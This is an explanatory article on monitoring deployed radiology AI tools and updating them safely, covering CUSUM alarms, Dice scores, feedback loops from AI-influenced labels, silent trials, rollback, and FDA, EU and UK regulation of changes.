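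The CUSUM formula can do this, with p set to the normal miss rate of 0.58% and R set to 2. Each miss the auditor finds adds 0.69 to the running total, and each clear image subtracts about 0.006. Several misses close together can therefore trigger an alarm before the hospital has completed 1,400 reads, and a long run of clear images cancels out an isolated miss.

### Monitoring in working departments

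The Mayo Clinic combines several of the less resource-intensive methods for its 17 in-house tools. Besides the crash alerts, weekly run counts and annual reviews described earlier, Cook and colleagues get an alert when a new scanner model appears or a numerical value, such as slice thickness, falls outside its previous range.

For four of the tools, radiologists can accept a result, reject it or send it to a specialist for correction. Cook and colleagues once noticed an unexpected peak in these responses for a tool that measures body composition. The tool had not changed, but a new user had been responding to its results by mistake while working with another tool's results, so the team improved its training materials.

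Three tools that outline organs or other structures also save the specialist's corrected version. The team measures the overlap between the AI's outline A and the corrected outline B with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

A value of 1 means the specialist changed nothing, and lower values mean larger corrections. Comparing values across scanners and image settings can show where a tool performs poorly, but a high value may also mean the specialist overlooked an error.

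Most of the Mayo tools outline structures or process images, so the people using the results can see many of the errors. But when a tool misses a nodule, it produces nothing for anyone to correct, so the Mayo methods would need a blinded audit or later diagnoses to detect a loss of sensitivity in such a tool.

In the FAMOS study, the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days. The researchers tried to retrieve the second site's data too late, so they could report changes in images and AI output at only one of the two sites. Many diagnoses take longer than 30 days to arrive, so a hospital with the same deletion rule could not match them to the tool's original scores.

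## Safe updating and the rules that govern it

Once monitoring shows that a tool's performance has declined, whoever updates it has to avoid training it on the errors its readers have accepted. The procedure below would interrupt this feedback loop at several points. Many of its elements appear in FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), or in the simulations on intensive-care records. No published study appears to have tested the whole procedure in a radiology department.

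| Step | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| 1. Record whether the reader saw the AI output first | Accepted errors look like independent diagnoses |
| 2. Keep some independently labelled cases out of training | The new version passes a test that contains the old version's errors |
| 3. Give less weight to labels the AI may have influenced, or leave them out | The new version learns those errors |
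| 4. Test both versions on the protected cases, overall and by subgroup | Forgetting, bio-creep and losses that an average hides |
| 5. Run the new version silently | Routing faults and thresholds that do not suit local scanners |
| 6. Release it with a rule for going back | Harm that begins only when readers see the output |

### Sorting the labels

The first step is easy, because software can log when it displays a result. For each case, the hospital stores the score, the software version, when the result appeared on the reader's screen and when the reader first recorded an opinion. In the Oslo trial, such a log would have shown which radiologists could have seen the tool's result before they signed their reports.

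A label is independent if it comes from a first reading saved before the AI's output appeared, from shadow deployment, from a blinded re-reading or from a biopsy. The AI may have influenced the decision to order the biopsy, but not what the pathologist saw under the microscope.

The hospital then splits the independently labelled cases by patient into a training set and a test set that developers cannot see. FDA asks manufacturers what information clinicians receive when they establish the reference standard, and whether errors in that standard are independent of the device's errors or positively correlated with them. When readers can see the AI's marks, the errors in their labels are likely to be correlated with the AI's errors.

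Independent labels will be scarce, so the hospital may still want to use labels that the AI influenced. Leaving out every flagged case would remove nearly all the positive images, but the hospital can instead estimate how often the influenced labels are right. Suppose the readers at the example hospital have accepted 925 flags, including half of all the false ones, and experts re-read a random 200 of those 925 cases without seeing the AI output. If the experts find disease in 97 of them (48.5%), the hospital can count each accepted flag as 0.485 of a positive case when it recalibrates the tool.

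With the 10 findings that readers added, this gives about 459 positives instead of the recorded 935. The true number is 500, and most of the shortfall is cases that both the tool and the readers missed, which only an audit of unflagged images can estimate. The weighting can help set an intercept, but it does not identify which flags were false, so the labels are still not safe for retraining.

### Comparing the old and new versions

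The manufacturer and the hospital should agree on the criteria for accepting a new version before they see any results. González and colleagues want manufacturers to decide in advance which measures count, how to weigh them, and what to do if a new version is better for some patients and worse for others. FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent one, which guards against bio-creep and against the loss of later gains. If a version fails for a reason the manufacturer cannot resolve, FDA expects the manufacturer to record the failure and not release that version.

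Running both versions on the same images saves a lot of labelling. If the two are equally sensitive but disagree on a share d of the images that show the finding, the number of such images needed to rule out a fall of Δ in sensitivity is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)² × d / Δ²

If d is 6%, Δ is five percentage points, the error rate is 5% and power is 80%, then n is about 150. Testing each version on a separate set of images would take about 450 positive images per version, assuming 90% sensitivity.

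Subgroups are harder to test because they provide fewer positive images. A scanner that takes a tenth of the example hospital's radiographs produces about 50 a month, so it would need three months to supply 150. Experts would also have to label all 3,000 images the scanner took in that time to find the positive ones, unless the hospital had another independent source of diagnoses. A hospital can realistically test only a few subgroups this way, and should choose those where earlier versions or similar tools have failed. Hospitals with the same scanner could also share their cases.

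### How a test set wears out

A protected test set loses its value if developers use it for many updates, even if none of its images enter the training data. Every test set has quirks that arise by chance, and choosing the version that scores best on it favours versions that happen to fit those quirks.

Suppose a manufacturer tests 20 versions of a model on a set with 200 positive images, and all 20 have a true sensitivity of 90%. If their errors are independent, the best one will score about 94% on average. The extra four points are luck and will disappear on new patients. Versions of the same model usually share many errors, so the exaggeration would be smaller. But developers who see which images a version got wrong can collect similar ones for training, and the next version may improve on the test without improving much elsewhere.

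FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this. An independent custodian could run the tests and report only whether a version passed, limit attempts, and replace some cases after each update. Replacing cases also keeps the test set relevant when scanners and patients change. Results on the new cases are not directly comparable with older ones, so the custodian should keep a copy of the original version of the AI and run it on the new cases too.

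### What a silent trial can reveal

In a silent trial, the new version runs on live cases without its output being used in patient care. The hospital can check that every scanner's images reach the software and that the flag rate is reasonable. The silent run in London, for example, showed that Google's mammography tool would recall far too many women.

A silent trial cannot reveal a feedback loop, because the loop depends on the AI's output influencing readers' reports, and readers never see the new version's output during the trial. Their reports will therefore be the same whether the new version makes errors they would readily accept or errors they would notice.

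The old version often stays on the screen during the trial, and its influence on the reports can make a better version look worse. Suppose the new version detects all 450 cases that the old one does and 25 of the 50 it missed. It also produces only half of the old version's false flags, and no new ones. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, compared with 90% for the old version. The inattentive readers from the earlier example have accepted half of the old version's false flags and found 10 of the cases it missed. If the cases they accepted or found are typical, measuring both versions against their reports gives these results:

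| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True errors | 1,000 | 500 |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 95% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 98.9% | 74% |
| Agreement with reports | 95.2% | 95.0% |

The new version loses credit whenever it correctly avoids a false flag that readers had accepted. A fair comparison needs blinded readings or a reference standard. With either, a silent trial can reveal errors the new version has already learned from contaminated labels, but not the errors its own output will cause.

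### Release and rollback

Detecting a new loop requires some independent readings after release. The hospital could choose 500 images a month at random and show readers the AI output only after they have saved an opinion. Suppose readers record the finding in 5% of these first readings but in 9.35% of images where they see the AI output from the start, as in the earlier example. They would report 25 positives among the 500 rather than the 47 expected at the higher rate, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. These patients would still benefit from the AI, because the reader would see its output before signing the report.

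Such a gap shows that the AI influences readers, but not that it misleads them, since a good tool also helps readers find more disease. To tell which is happening, experts would have to re-read a sample of the positive cases without the AI output.

The hospital should decide before release which results will make it return to the old version, such as a flag rate that stays outside its control limits for two days or an audit that finds too many missed cases. FDA lists rollback criteria among the points a manufacturer's plan may need to cover. Awais and Rehman add that each hospital should specify who can pause or withdraw a tool, and how the hospital, the vendor and the users share liability.

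Restoring the old software does not correct the labels that readers recorded while using the faulty version. The hospital has to mark those reports so that nobody trains the next version on them, which is easy if it has stored the version number with every case. Restoring the old version helps only if the update caused the problem. If a new scanner caused it, the old version may be no better, and the hospital may have to stop using the tool on that scanner's images.

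### Reversible changes and a frozen monitor

Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, proposes temporary updates for tools that outline organs or lesions. When a clinician corrects an outline, the software adapts immediately to that patient's scan, then discards the change when the case is finished. A bad correction therefore doesn't affect later cases.

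A separate, frozen monitor decides whether each change may stand. Its parameters are fixed, its developers calibrate it on cases that play no part in the adaptation, and it never learns from the correction that prompted the change. Zhu also penalizes changes that make the model worse on a protected reference set. If L₀ is the original model's error on that set and L the adapted model's, the penalty is

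λ × max(0, L − L₀ − ε)

where ε is the loss that the developers will tolerate and λ the weight they give to any loss beyond it. The comparison is always with the original, which guards against bio-creep. If the monitor rejects a change, the software restores the previous state and either asks the clinician another question or hands over the case for full review. Zhu wants developers to report how often this happens, because a system that never rolls back has either perfect updates or a monitor that does nothing.

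A click gives the software very little information, but a new scanner can change an image in many ways at once. Zhu therefore argues that the software should first estimate whether any small correction could produce an acceptable outline, and request a correction only if one could. Otherwise, the clinician should take over.

Lessons from a correction can outlast the case only if several readers independently make the same kind of correction in similar circumstances. If one reader makes it repeatedly, it affects only that reader's settings, and a correction made once expires. Zhu acknowledges that this rule delays learning from a lone specialist who is right.

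The rule would filter out many careless corrections, but not errors that readers accept. If five readers all leave the same wrong outline unchanged, there is no correction to learn from. The frozen monitor may also go out of date. If it was calibrated on last year's images, it may give wrong results on images from a new scanner. Zhu presents hypotheses and a plan for testing them, not experimental results, and makes no claim about tools that detect or diagnose disease.

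### Choosing the kind of update

For detection tools, occasional updates to a locked model seem safer than updates after every case. Updating after every case leaves no time for a protected test or a silent trial, and the labels available immediately come mostly from readers who have seen the tool's output. However, an adaptive tool can respond to a new scanner within days, while a locked one may perform poorly until its next version arrives. González and colleagues report that in July 2023, only seven of 35 European certification bodies on one list offered audits within a year, so that wait can be long.

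One compromise is to let the software recalibrate itself within fixed limits, which FDA suggests manufacturers define for automatic updates. Suppose the example hospital allows the intercept to move by at most 0.3 from its original value. This limit would have stopped the first update in the earlier feedback loop, which would have added 0.67 to every logit, but also the correct shift of 0.75 after the prevalence doubled. The limit can't separate wrong updates from correct ones, but stopping them gives a person the chance to investigate. A limit of 0.3 on each update, with no limit on the total change, would only slow the loop down.

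If a new threshold is enough, it is usually better than retraining, because the hospital needs fewer cases to test it and can reverse it in minutes. Retraining is safer if developers still have their old cases, which help limit forgetting and error amplification, but González and colleagues point out that privacy law may prevent developers from keeping all their data.

A manufacturer has more cases and more engineers than a single hospital, but one version for all customers may work poorly at some of them. Local versions solve this but require many more tests. A manufacturer with 300 customers and two updates a year would have to validate 600 versions annually. It is more practical for the manufacturer to retrain one network for everyone and for each hospital to test it and choose a threshold. Hospitals where the new version performs worse should be able to keep the old one, and FDA asks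 manufacturers whether users can opt out of updates.

### What US manufacturers may change

In the United States, manufacturers generally need a new authorization before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law exempts changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which FDA reviews together with the device.

The plan has three parts, which are a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. FDA has kept this structure in the current edition of its guidance, which it issued on August 18, 2025, according to the National Law Review. Although the guidance is not binding, selling a device that was changed in breach of an authorized plan is generally illegal.

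One hypothetical example in the 2024 edition concerns software that checks chest radiographs for misplaced feeding tubes. Others concern skin images and ventilator settings. The table summarizes how FDA would treat several changes.

| Allowed if the plan covers it | Needs a new submission in FDA's examples |
|---|---|
| Retraining to detect more misplaced feeding tubes | Adding detection of pneumothorax |
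| Adding X-ray machines on which the tool performs equally well | Switching to a thermal camera the plan does not mention |
| Adapting the model to particular hospitals | Using a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

The rule on reference standards matters most for preventing a feedback loop. A manufacturer whose plan promises labels from blinded experts cannot switch to routine reports to save money. But FDA does not prescribe one reference standard for every device, and its questions about correlated errors are recommendations. How well a plan prevents the loop therefore depends on what the manufacturer proposes and what FDA's reviewers accept.

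FDA also sought advice on monitoring on September 30, 2025 (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), it asked what prompts closer evaluation of a device, how organizations use clinicians' feedback in model updates, and how patterns of use affect performance over time. The comment period closed on December 1, 2025. FDA stated that the request proposed no change in policy, so it created no new duties.

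A separate FDA draft from January 2025 covers the whole life of an AI device. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes FDA's advice that manufacturers should generally have a plan to monitor a product's performance after it goes on sale. MedTech Dive reports that FDA's device center plans to finalize the draft.

### EU and UK rules

The EU's AI Act addresses both feedback loops and automation bias. Article 15 covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Their developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must take measures against any feedback loops that remain. A locked tool that its manufacturer retrains on radiologists' reports may fall outside this wording. Article 10 partly covers such tools by requiring providers to examine their training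 data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, because warnings and training gave readers little reliable protection in the experiments described earlier. The article does not require providers to measure how often readers accept wrong output.

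These duties do not yet apply to radiology tools. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They cover devices that need approval from an outside body, which includes most diagnostic software. A revision of the medical device rules, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, could still exempt these devices from the direct application of most high-risk duties.

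The AI Act has its own version of a change control plan. Under Article 43, if the provider specifies changes to a learning system at its first assessment, those changes do not count as substantial modifications and need no new assessment under the Act. They must still meet the requirements for approving changes in the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies.

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, radiology AI falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces, while Northern Ireland follows EU device rules. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents. The MHRA, FDA and Health Canada published non-binding joint principles for change control plans in 2023. None of these British rules deals specifically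 with feedback loops.

### When a hospital takes on a manufacturer's duties

A hospital that recalibrates a tool itself may take on a manufacturer's duties, depending on what it changes. Choosing a threshold within the range the manufacturer provides is normally part of using the product. The legislation distinguishes between adjusting a tool and modifying it much as Awais and Rehman do.

Under Article 16 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, Article 25 will do the same for anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system. EU law partly exempts devices that hospitals make for their own patients, provided that, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs. US rules define a remanufacturer as anyone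 who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use. The MHRA warns British hospitals that modifying a device may count as manufacturing a new one.

The rules are least clear when a hospital leaves the vendor's software alone but adjusts its scores with its own formula, such as an intercept shift. The formula changes which patients are flagged and could itself count as medical device software. Before using one, a hospital should ask the vendor whether the product's specifications allow it, and ask the regulator if they do not.
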